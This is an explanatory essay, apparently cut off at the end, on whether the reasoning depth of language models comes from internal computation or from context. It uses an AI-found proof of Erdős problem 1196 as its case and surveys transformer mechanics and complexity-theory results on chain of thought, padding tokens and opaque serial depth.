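# Does apparent depth in language model reasoning come from internal computation or from the context?

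## How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chat system such as ChatGPT builds an answer by repeatedly picking one piece, adding it to the text, and running the network again. The strongest systems now write pages of working before they answer, and many can search the web or run programs as they work. When one of them answers a short question with an idea that specialists had missed, the idea may come mostly from computation inside the network, or it may depend heavily on the context, which includes the wording of the request, the written working, and the tools. Both accounts have defenders, and a proof from April 2026 shows why it is hard to choose between them.

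### The Erdős 1196 proof

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave an open problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI sold to subscribers. The problem goes back to a 1966 conjecture of Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Each member *a* is given the weight 1/(*a* log *a*). The problem is whether the sum of the weights can exceed 1 by more than a vanishing amount when every member of the set is large. The full statement takes about forty words in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, an entry in a catalogue of formally stated conjectures. The best earlier bound, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 1.399. The model returned a proof that the limit is 1.

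The proof uses chains of numbers in which each divides the next. A primitive set can meet such a chain at most once. So if a random chain passes through each large *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*), the weights of a primitive set are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, and they cannot add up to much more than 1. The hard part is finding such a chain. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on his blog What's new, that this weakens the bound by a constant factor. The new chain divides *n* by *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, where Λ(*q*) equals log *p* if *q* is a power of the prime *p* and zero otherwise. From 12 it moves to 4 with probability 0.44, and to 6 or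 to 3 with probability 0.28 each. When the chain is reversed to climb from 1, it passes through each large *n* with very nearly the probability the proof needs.

The function Λ is a standard tool in number theory. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*) that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same sequence of moves, and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues (2026), including Price, Lichtman and Tao, attribute the first proof to "an autonomous run" of the model. They then rewrote the proof and used its method to settle further conjectures. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant.

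Commenters have credited both the model and the prompt for the solution. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who co-wrote the paper, said the model had taken a creative step that mathematicians had overlooked for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports his remark and notes that he expected to join OpenAI soon. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) says Price entered the problem "without other information", but this is contradicted by the prompt that users quoted in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a Hacker News thread opened by pr337h4m. That prompt forbade the model to search the internet, announced a test of "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and ended with a reminder that the argument might need such elements. One commenter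 thought the ban on searching was the key, because a search might have led the model to conclude that the problem was out of reach. Another wondered whether the request for unconventional ideas was responsible. The interface also logged 80 minutes and 17 seconds of reasoning before the model answered.

The role of the setup around the model is more obvious in a later case. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about graphs from the 1970s, and published the prompt. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described most of that prompt as "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort. OpenAI told the model to divide work among as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The proof needed few new ideas, however,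 so it is weak evidence about where an unexpected method comes from.

Anecdotes like this often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and parts of a solution may already have been in the training data. Casual repetitions don't help much either. One Hacker News user tried Price's prompt on ChatGPT's free plan and got nowhere near a proof. The free plan offers a different model and far less reasoning time, so the comparison changes two things at once and doesn't show that the network made the difference. Understanding exactly what changed requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

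### One token's path through the layers

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Its context is all the tokens it can read when it produces the next one, including instructions, the question, any documents or tool results, and whatever the model has written so far.

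*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) specifies, for a calculation, an example design with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 28 layers, and about 91 billion weights. Weights are the numbers that determine what every part of the network does. Training sets them and ordinary use does not change them, so the model uses the same weights to respond to a question about primes and a request for a recipe.

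Suppose that "primitive" in Price's question is a single token. The network first looks it up in an embedding table and gets a vector of 2,048 numbers. At this point the vector is the same as it would be in a sentence about primitive art. It then goes through the 28 layers, and each of them does two things to it. An attention block brings in material from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at this one position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

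*x* → *x* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs), then *x* → *x* + (feed-forward output).

*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and others, sets out these equations. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, an idea that course notes from Bau Lab, an academic research group, trace to the 2021 paper. Layers communicate through this stream. *Talking Heads* found that in two older models, some layers write a feature into a small part of the stream and later layers read it from there.

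Attention connects each word to the text before it. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. In these models, the head compares the query at the current position only with the keys at that position and earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the values. If "set" or "integers" came earlier in the text, a head might add information about them to the vector for "primitive".

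After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into 151,936 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, called the output distribution. The system discards the distribution at the position of "primitive" because the prompt already contains the next word. At the last position of the prompt, the system draws the first token of the reply from the distribution.

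A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next token. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however difficult the choice of token is. The example design uses the same 28 layers to produce a comma as to produce the token that commits a proof to one method. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another within a single pass, although many computations can run in parallel.

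### Stored states, and the way back to the first layer

Every position in the context goes through all the layers. The hardware can process a prompt's positions together because all the tokens are available from the start. Generating the reply is slower because the model must produce each new token before it can process that token's position.

At each layer, the system stores the keys and values of every position so far in a key-value cache. Attention at a new position reads them from there, so the system doesn't have to recompute them. The cache saves time and, apart from rounding, leaves the output unchanged. It also shows that later positions have access to more than the visible text. If the network worked out something about primitive sets while processing the question, a trace of that calculation is still available hundreds of tokens later, even if the result never appeared in the text.

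Information inside the network can move forward along the text and up through the layers, but not down, and much of the dispute depends on this restriction on access. What layer 20 produces at one position is available to layer 21 at that position and later ones, but never to layer 5. Suppose a calculation needs the product of 17 and 24, and then several further steps that use it. If the network computes 408 only near its top, few layers are left for those steps, and the earlier layers can't use the result at the next position either.

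Writing the number down does. When the system draws "408" from the output distribution and appends it to the context, the number goes through the embedding table and enters the first layer of the next position with the whole stack above it. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the point, the written text of a standard transformer is its only channel from later layers to earlier ones. It is a narrow one. A choice among 151,936 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector behind that choice holds 2,048 numbers. (Designs that apply some layers repeatedly loosen the restriction; Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays an anonymous source's claim that OpenAI's Astra model does this.)

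In written reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps as text and draws on them when it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, typically by rewarding reasoning that ends in correct answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers must write out their reasoning to solve hard enough tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also treats the text as a necessary part of the computation on such tasks. On this view, the network and its written reasoning are both part of the explanation of the Erdős proof, not rival explanations, because the network produced every token of the reasoning and could not have completed a long argument without it.

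The harness is the software around the model. It supplies standing instructions, runs tools, manages memory, and may start several copies of the model and pass messages between them. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context as more tokens. Usually, a search engine or calculator affects the answer only through these tokens. Price's instruction not to search was also just text in the context. A harness can prevent searches much more reliably by removing the search tool.

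By the time the model finished, the forty-word question was almost certainly a tiny part of its context. At an assumed rate of ten tokens a second, 80 minutes and 17 seconds of reasoning would have added about 48,000 tokens, though the real figure may be quite different.

### Three effects of a longer context

People who say that a model did better "because it had more context" usually mean that it had more information. A theorem from a paper or the error message from a failed program gives the network information that was in neither its weights nor the question. Instructions also count as context. Price's remark about creative elements contains no number theory, but it can change which continuations are probable, and therefore which method the model tries first.

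Extra tokens also give a model more positions to compute in, even if the tokens have no content. Adding a hundred dots after a question makes the example design perform 2,800 more layer computations, each with access to the question through attention. These dots, which experimenters call filler tokens, add parallel computation but barely any sequential computation, because they are in place from the start and none of them can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The dots also have to come after the question, since computation at an earlier position has no access to it.

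The third effect is distance, which can do harm. As a context grows, related parts may end up far apart, and a lot of other text takes a share of the attention. Suppose the one relevant token comes earlier in the context and scores 5 higher than every other token. Among *T* tokens, its share of the attention is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *T* − 1), which is 60 per cent for a hundred tokens and 1.5 per cent for ten thousand. A longer context therefore tends to dilute attention to the relevant token, though training can counter this by teaching a head to score that token higher. Many models also build the distance between two tokens into the score itself, so position affects attention separately from the number of tokens.

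In ordinary use, these effects occur together. A search result may add a useful fact along with two thousand tokens of clutter, and the model may then do worse than if it had never seen the page. Long written reasoning adds another effect, because the model's output is fed back in at the first layer, which doesn't happen with a long prompt. A model may therefore depend heavily on ten thousand tokens of its own reasoning even if it gains nothing from ten thousand extra tokens of prompt.

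## What "depth" and "independent of context" can mean

People who call a language model's reasoning "deep" may mean that the answer is good, that it took many sequential steps, or that producing it used much of the network. An answer can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in the others. "Independent of context" is just as ambiguous, because an answer may depend on some features of the context and not on others.

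### Quality, steps and layers

Quality is judged from the output. The Decoder quotes Tao's view that the Erdős proof links the structure of whole numbers to Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on the current state), and that this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. He could make that judgement without knowing anything about GPT-5.4 Pro. Quality also depends on what other people have tried. Alexeev and colleagues believe that researchers had overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Erdős, even though the method's central formula was a standard tool. An output with this sort of quality can be called a non-obvious proposal, meaning a correct or useful approach that neither the prompt nor the standard method for that kind of problem suggests.

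Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but adding pairs at the same time takes only three rounds, so the serial depth is three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely using circuits, in which each gate performs a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to one. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Because many circuits can compute the same function, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes its function, within a limit on size. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so in practice they report the depth of a circuit that works as an upper bound.

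The same paper defines opaque serial depth as the greatest serial depth a system can reach between two readable steps, such as written tokens. A model that writes out a long derivation can have a large overall serial depth but a much smaller opaque serial depth.

Counting layers is a poor way to count sequential steps, because it isn't clear what should count as a layer and a single layer contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its serial depth is at most 9. For the 28-layer example design described earlier, their software computes an upper bound of 4,096.

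A network may also have layers that contribute little to a particular token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tried to measure how many layers a token needs. After each layer, they converted the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the network ended there. A token "settles" at the first layer where these probabilities are close enough to those of the final output. They count a token as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). In one answer they plot, words such as "and" often settled early, while the symbols after "+" or "=" settled late.

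They then sampled 25 answers to each question from eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science problems. They sorted the answers into five bins by the share of deep-thinking tokens and compared accuracy across the bins. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the share of deep-thinking tokens and −0.594 for answer length, so longer answers tended to be less accurate. These figures look stronger than they are, because averaging answers into five bins removes most of the noise, and hard questions probably lead to both long answers and mistakes. Two of the 32 combinations of model and problem set also gave negative correlations for deep-thinking tokens, one of them −0.657. A token that settles late also doesn't necessarily result from a long chain of steps. The network may have retrieved a fact in a late layer, or computed the answer early in a form that the final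 matrix can't decode.

### A giant lookup table and a very long sum

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose computation contributes almost nothing to the quality of its replies. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one side's contributions are sensible. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random, and types its next sentence. It can converse sensibly this way for an hour on any subject. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for a clever pun belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

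A machine that only looks up stored answers would produce very high-quality output if its programmers had included brilliant answers to mathematical problems. It would have very little serial depth for its size, because a lookup takes few steps, and it would have no layers. A child who has memorized the multiplication table does the same thing on a small scale. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses this example to show that enough memory can reduce computation to a minimum.

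No language model could be a complete table of this kind. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the table is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and soon becomes too large for the observable universe. The example design's vocabulary allows about 10²⁵⁹ prompts of fifty tokens, but the network has only about 10¹¹ weights. But a model could still have stored answers to the few thousand questions people are most likely to test it on.

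Lookup tables are also the reason the definition of serial depth limits circuit size. Any function has a circuit that lists the right output for every input, and such a circuit can be shallower than the network it replaces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's parameter count. They think it unreasonable to say that a system doesn't reason in sequence just because someone could, in principle, have stored all its answers in advance.

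Block distinguishes his machine, whose replies were all written beforehand by someone, from a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, which he says would have an intelligence of its own. This is his answer to the objection that every computer program only repeats the intelligence of its programmers. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence that the man is good at chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, so its internal processes are not what matters. On either view, a single impressive answer from a language model is not enough to judge whether the model is intelligent. On Block's view, investigators also have to find out how the model produced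 the answer, and on the opposing view they need to see much more of the model's behaviour.

A one-word answer can also require a long computation. One example is the task of squaring 7, dividing by a certain 300-digit number and keeping the remainder, then repeating this a million times, starting each time from the last remainder, and saying whether the final result is odd or even. For someone who can't factor the 300-digit number, there is no known way to work out the answer without doing all million steps in order. A random guess would still be right half the time.

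The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as, roughly, the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. By this measure the word "even" is shallow, since a tiny program can print it at once. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) describes a "slow growth law" for logical depth: a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. So if a table instantly produces a deep proof, the depth was already in the table. If a model quickly turned a simple question into a logically deep proof, most of the depth would probably have been in its weights, which took an enormous computation to set. The speed of an answer is therefore weak evidence of how much work went into it. No general procedure can calculate logical depth, however, so the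 law can't be used to work out how much of a particular proof came from training.

### Four claims about context

Saying that an answer was independent of its context means that the model would have done just as well if the context had been different. Let *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*) be the probability that the answer contains the target idea, given *n* input tokens, relevant information *i*, written reasoning *w* and tools *t*. The probability is over the system's random sampling of tokens, so estimating it takes repeated runs. This gives four separate claims, each about what happens when one factor changes (marked with a prime) and the rest stay fixed. The results in the table are invented.

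| Independence from | Claim | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*) ≈ *p*(*n*′, *i*, *w*, *t*) | 0.30 becomes 0.29 when irrelevant text makes the prompt ten times longer |
| Information | *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*) ≈ *p*(*n*, *i*′, *w*, *t*) | 0.30 becomes 0.80 when a hint replaces neutral text of equal length |
| Written reasoning | *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*) ≈ *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*′, *t*) | 0.30 becomes 0.02 when the model must answer at once |
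| Tools | *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*) ≈ *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*′) | 0.30 stays at 0.30 without a search engine |

This imaginary model is independent of length and tools, at least over the range tested, but it depends heavily on information and written reasoning. Someone could truthfully say that context made no difference by reporting only the top row, or that it made nearly all the difference by reporting only the third.

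Each claim needs a range and a margin of error. A model that does as well with ten thousand tokens as with a thousand may still fail with a million. The model must also succeed some of the time, because if *p* is zero under every condition, all four claims are trivially true.

It is hard to change one factor while holding the others fixed. Deleting a hint also shortens the prompt, so an experimenter has to replace it with neutral text. A search adds tokens as well as facts. Written reasoning is the hardest factor to fix because the model produces it in response to everything else. An experimenter can fix *w* by giving the model the same number of reasoning tokens each time or by inserting the same reasoning text, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. If a hint helps only by leading the model to write better reasoning, it raises *p* when the number of tokens is fixed but has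 no effect when the text is fixed. Factors can also interact, as when a search helps only if the prompt omits a fact, so the four differences aren't separate shares of the credit for an answer.

Nobody has published an estimate of *p* for the Erdős proof under any conditions. Price's success came from a single prompt, which shows only that the probability was above zero. Alexeev and colleagues add that a similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. This second proof makes a fluke less likely, but the success rate can't be estimated without knowing how many runs failed.

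### The argument from a short prompt

The Erdős case invites a simple argument: the prompt was short, so the depth was internal. Written out in full, it has four premises.

1. The prompt was short.
2. A short prompt gives the model little information about the solution.
3. The prompt was the model's whole context, so everything else in the answer came from inside the network.
4. Whatever came from inside the network, the network worked out while answering.

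It would follow that the answer's depth came from internal computation. The first premise is true of Price's prompt, which added only a few sentences to a forty-word problem, but the other three premises are doubtful.

The length of a prompt is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the solution. Picking out one of a thousand known techniques takes about 10 bits, and a single token can carry up to 17. Adding "use the von Mangoldt function" (the Λ of the proof) would have given the model much of what specialists had missed while keeping the prompt short. Price gave no such hint. The version of his prompt in the Hacker News thread that pr337h4m opened does place the problem in "number theory and primitive sets", and it requires a full proof or disproof that rests on no unproved assumption. That requirement may have made the model less likely to stop at a partial result, but we can't tell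 from one run.

The third premise leaves out the context that the model wrote for itself, which was probably much longer than Price's prompt in the Erdős case. A short prompt is evidence about *n*, and perhaps about *i*, but not about *w*. The premise also fails when the model has a search engine, because a six-word question can bring whole articles into the context.

The lookup table is a counterexample to the last premise, because its answers are internal but the machine doesn't work them out when someone asks for them. Similarly, a model that had memorised a proof during training might reproduce it from a short or long prompt, with or without written reasoning and tools. It would then pass all four tests of independence, possibly with better results than a model that had to find the proof itself. Strong context-independence is therefore compatible with no reasoning at all, and distinguishing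 recall from invention takes a different kind of evidence. In the Erdős case, the model is unlikely to have memorised a whole proof, since Lichtman and other specialists knew of none, but the formula was almost certainly in its training data.

The argument does support a weaker conclusion. If the model used no tools, then whatever the answer contained beyond the prompt came from the weights, the computation that used them, and the random choice of tokens. This holds whether the model recalled a memorised proof, had an insight in a single forward pass, or spent 80 minutes on written trial and error. The case also shows that a long prompt wasn't necessary, but not that prompt length makes no difference.

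### What counts as a bare problem

A system can't reliably solve different problems if its answers are independent of everything in the prompt. Suppose a thousand problems each need a different idea, and the system proposes one idea per answer. If the prompt has no effect on the system, it proposes each idea with the same probability whatever the problem. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so its average success rate across the problems is at most one in a thousand.

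The useful claim is that a model needs only a bare problem statement, with the definitions and the question but no suggested method, encouragement, worked examples or background papers. If *i*₀ is the information in the bare statement and *i* is the information in the full prompt, the claim is that *p*(*n*, *i*₀, *w*, *t*) ≈ *p*(*n*, *i*, *w*, *t*). This can be true even if some other hint would help, as some hint would for almost any model that sometimes fails. An experimenter could test the claim on Price's prompt by removing the talk of novelty and creativity, switching off the search tool instead of forbidding its use, and running both versions many times.

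Even a problem statement with no added hints can contain clues. The weights in the Erdős problem contain a logarithm, and the proof relies on the fact that the values of Λ(*q*) over all divisors *q* of *n* sum to log *n*. Someone who knew that identity might think of it on reading the question. There is no evidence that the model found the method this way, but the possibility means that there is no sharp distinction between a problem and a hint. Readers can also usually tell from an open conjecture which answer an expert expects. Testing the model on several wordings of the same problem would show how much the result depends on the wording mathematicians chose.

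### Why "internal" and "contextual" are not rivals

A language model computes every token from both its weights and its context, so asking which contributed more is as meaningless as asking whether the 2 or the 3 contributes more to the product 2 × 3. But we can ask what happens when one of them changes. The four independence claims concern changes to the context, or to the tools that feed it, while the network stays the same. An experimenter can also keep the context and substitute a different network to test whether the idea depends on that particular model.

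Written reasoning is both internal and contextual. So when Alexeev and colleagues call the first run "autonomous", they mean that no person steered it. The model may still have depended on its own notes at every stage.

The plot by Chen and colleagues gives a small example of how internal computation and context combine. In one answer, the model wrote the number 13 several times. The first time, its prediction settled only in the deeper layers. With later repetitions, it gradually settled in earlier ones. The model still computed the token each time, but it apparently needed fewer layers once the number was in the text.

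## How many dependent steps fit in one forward pass

A token may settle at an early or late layer, but its computation cannot use more layers than the network has. This limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it has to write something down. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and hardware problems require, describes this limit both with proofs about the kinds of problem a transformer can solve in a single pass and with a numerical bound for a particular model.

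### The depth of a circuit and its size

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps cups a thousand times, and asks where the ball is. Following the ball takes a thousand dependent steps. A team could do it faster if 500 people each merged two consecutive swaps into one rule that gives every cup's new position. Then 250 people could merge those rules in pairs, and so on. After ten rounds, a single rule remains that gives the ball's final position immediately.

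The team still carries out 999 merges, as one person would, but it finishes sooner because most of them happen side by side. In a circuit, the number of gates measures the total work, and the depth measures the time it would take if every gate had its own processor. The depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size therefore measures the serial work, which extra processors can't speed up. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the million repeated squarings described earlier, so a team of any practical size would be little faster at those than one person.

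### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers regardless of prompt length. Theorists model it as a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*, with fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Attention combines information from every position at once, so the gates may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve using threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

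Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, is proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length. This is enough to point to any position in the input but not enough to pack a long input into one vector. They also require a single low-memory procedure to build the circuits for all input lengths, which rules out storing a separate solution for each length. TC⁰ still includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and sorting lists.

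Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the many results of this kind in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They note that small choices in the idealised model, such as how attention weights its inputs and how many bits each number has, can significantly change what it can compute.

To name something a transformer can't do in one pass, theorists need a problem outside TC⁰, and for most problems of interest they have to rely on conjectures. TC⁰ is at the bottom of a chain of classes, each of which contains the one before it:

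TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP.

NC¹ allows only two-input gates, but circuit depth may grow in proportion to log *n*. L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*, and NL those it could solve with the same memory if it could also make lucky guesses. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most experts expect all these classes to differ, but nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes do, or even that TC⁰ differs from NP.

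With no limit on the number of swaps, the cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, meaning that if fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer can solve it in one pass for every number of swaps. Working out whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is among the hardest problems in P, so if TC⁰ ≠ P, no transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

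These limits apply to inputs that can grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. If each round of merging swaps took two layers, a 28-layer network could do 14 rounds, enough to merge 16,384 swaps. The proofs concern what some choice of weights could compute, so they don't establish whether training would teach a network to do this. They also concern exact solutions, but a model that finds a good idea one time in twenty may be very useful.

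In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that correctly carries out instructions written in its prompt as TC⁰ circuits. A prompt can therefore supply a method that the weights lack, but it can't add layers.

### What written steps add

The TC⁰ limit doesn't cover written reasoning, because the model's output becomes new input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed that case. Let CoT(*t*) be the problems that some transformer can solve if it writes *t* tokens before its answer, where *t* may depend on *n*. Let TIME(*t*) be the problems that a Turing machine, a standard simple model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to *t*. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, their result is

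TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

The left side holds because the model can write one token for each step of the machine, and attention can retrieve the contents of a memory cell by finding the latest token that changed it. The right side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in roughly quadratic time, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can solve | Why a limit remains |
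|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | The cup problem is out of reach if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L | Finding out whether a route exists through one-way streets is out of reach if L ≠ NL |
| About *n* | The cup problem, and any other that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve | Some problems provably take much longer than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P | The hardest problems in NP are out of reach if P ≠ NP |

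In theory, therefore, a few written tokens add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number would help. A polynomial number can be very large. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, *n*³ is a billion.

The general claim that more writing gives more power needs no conjecture. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any *r*(*n*) of at least *n* that meets some mild conditions, and any ε above zero, CoT(*r*(*n*)) is strictly smaller than CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε)). They start from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which established that computers with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. The inclusions above give the chain

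CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*³) ⊆ CoT(*t*³) ⊆ TIME(*t*⁹) ⊆ CoT(*t*⁹).

If the two ends were equal, all the classes between them would be equal too, including TIME(*t*³) and TIME(*t*⁹), which would contradict the theorem. Le and colleagues then reduce the gap's exponent from 9 to 1 + ε by adding blank symbols to the inputs, a standard technique that they had to adapt to transformers.

CoT(*n*) includes every problem a transformer can answer immediately. So there are problems that no transformer, however large, can answer immediately at every input length, but that some transformer can solve by writing about *n*^1.01 tokens. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not whether any problem mathematicians care about is one of them.

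### What blank tokens add

Filler tokens (also known as padding or pause tokens) can let a model run many tests in parallel. For example, a model might have to determine whether any three numbers in a list of a hundred add up to zero. There are a million ordered ways to pick three numbers, allowing repeats. A million filler tokens could each test one of them at the same time, and an attention head could then check whether any test succeeded. The longest chain of dependent steps is hardly longer than it would be for one test.

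*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) identifies which problems a transformer can solve when blank tokens are added to its input. Adding *n*ᵏ blanks to an input of length *n* gives the transformer one position for every choice of *k* places in the input. If the number of blanks may be any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Written reasoning of polynomial length lets it solve every problem in P, so written reasoning is more powerful than padding if TC⁰ ≠ P.

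*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. With enough pause tokens, these transformers can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰, which allows only AND, OR and NOT gates and is weaker than TC⁰. They can compute only some of those functions without pause tokens, at least if the weights may differ between input lengths. The proof assigns a pause token to each gate and each wire of a circuit, and uses two transformer layers to carry out each circuit layer. A 28-layer transformer can therefore carry out 14 circuit layers this way, and adding more pause tokens doesn't raise that number.

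London and Kanade also prove that, for any fixed number of layers, deeper networks can solve problems that shallower ones can't, even when both get any polynomial number of pause tokens. The proof uses Johan Håstad's theorem about AND and OR circuits and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Pause tokens can still help in practice, as they did when London and Kanade trained two-layer networks to tell whether a string had an odd number of 1s.

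### A number for one model

Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between two readable points. It can be used to compare two actual models of fixed size, which complexity classes can't do because they describe how requirements grow with the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an algorithm that finds an upper bound on this depth by working backwards from each readable point. At every operation, it adds that operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops at another readable point. Multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to one number counts as 1. Adding *m* numbers counts as log₂ *m*, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

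The tiny network mentioned earlier, with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, shows how this works:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), for a depth of 3.

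The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers. In 52 of them, attention reaches back over a window of only 1,024 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 185. In the other ten, attention covers all *T* tokens of the context, and each has a depth of 165 + 2 log₂ *T*. Looking up the input token, a final normalisation and the scores for the next token add 52. The bound is therefore

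52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ *T*) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*.

The bound depends on the length of the context only because each of the ten layers adds up *T* numbers twice, once to make the attention weights sum to one and once to average the values. Making the context 128 times as long, from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, raises log₂ *T* from 10 to 17 and the bound from 11,522 to 11,662, an increase of 1.2 per cent.

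Parallel work grows much faster. In each of the ten layers, the last position compares its query with 128 times as many keys, and the total number of comparisons across all positions rises about 16,000-fold. A long prompt can therefore help a model in one pass by providing more information or allowing more parallel work, but it hardly lengthens the chain of steps the model can perform.

The figure of 11,662 counts elementary operations, not reasoning steps. A single unit uses 14 levels of depth just to compute a weighted sum of 5,376 numbers. The figure is also only an upper bound, and it depends heavily on the counting method. For the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software gives 5,728 and their calculation by hand gives 4,490. A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later lowered the figure for the same model to 1,954 by using a different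 definition of a gate and looking harder for shortcuts.

### Depth follows the number of layers

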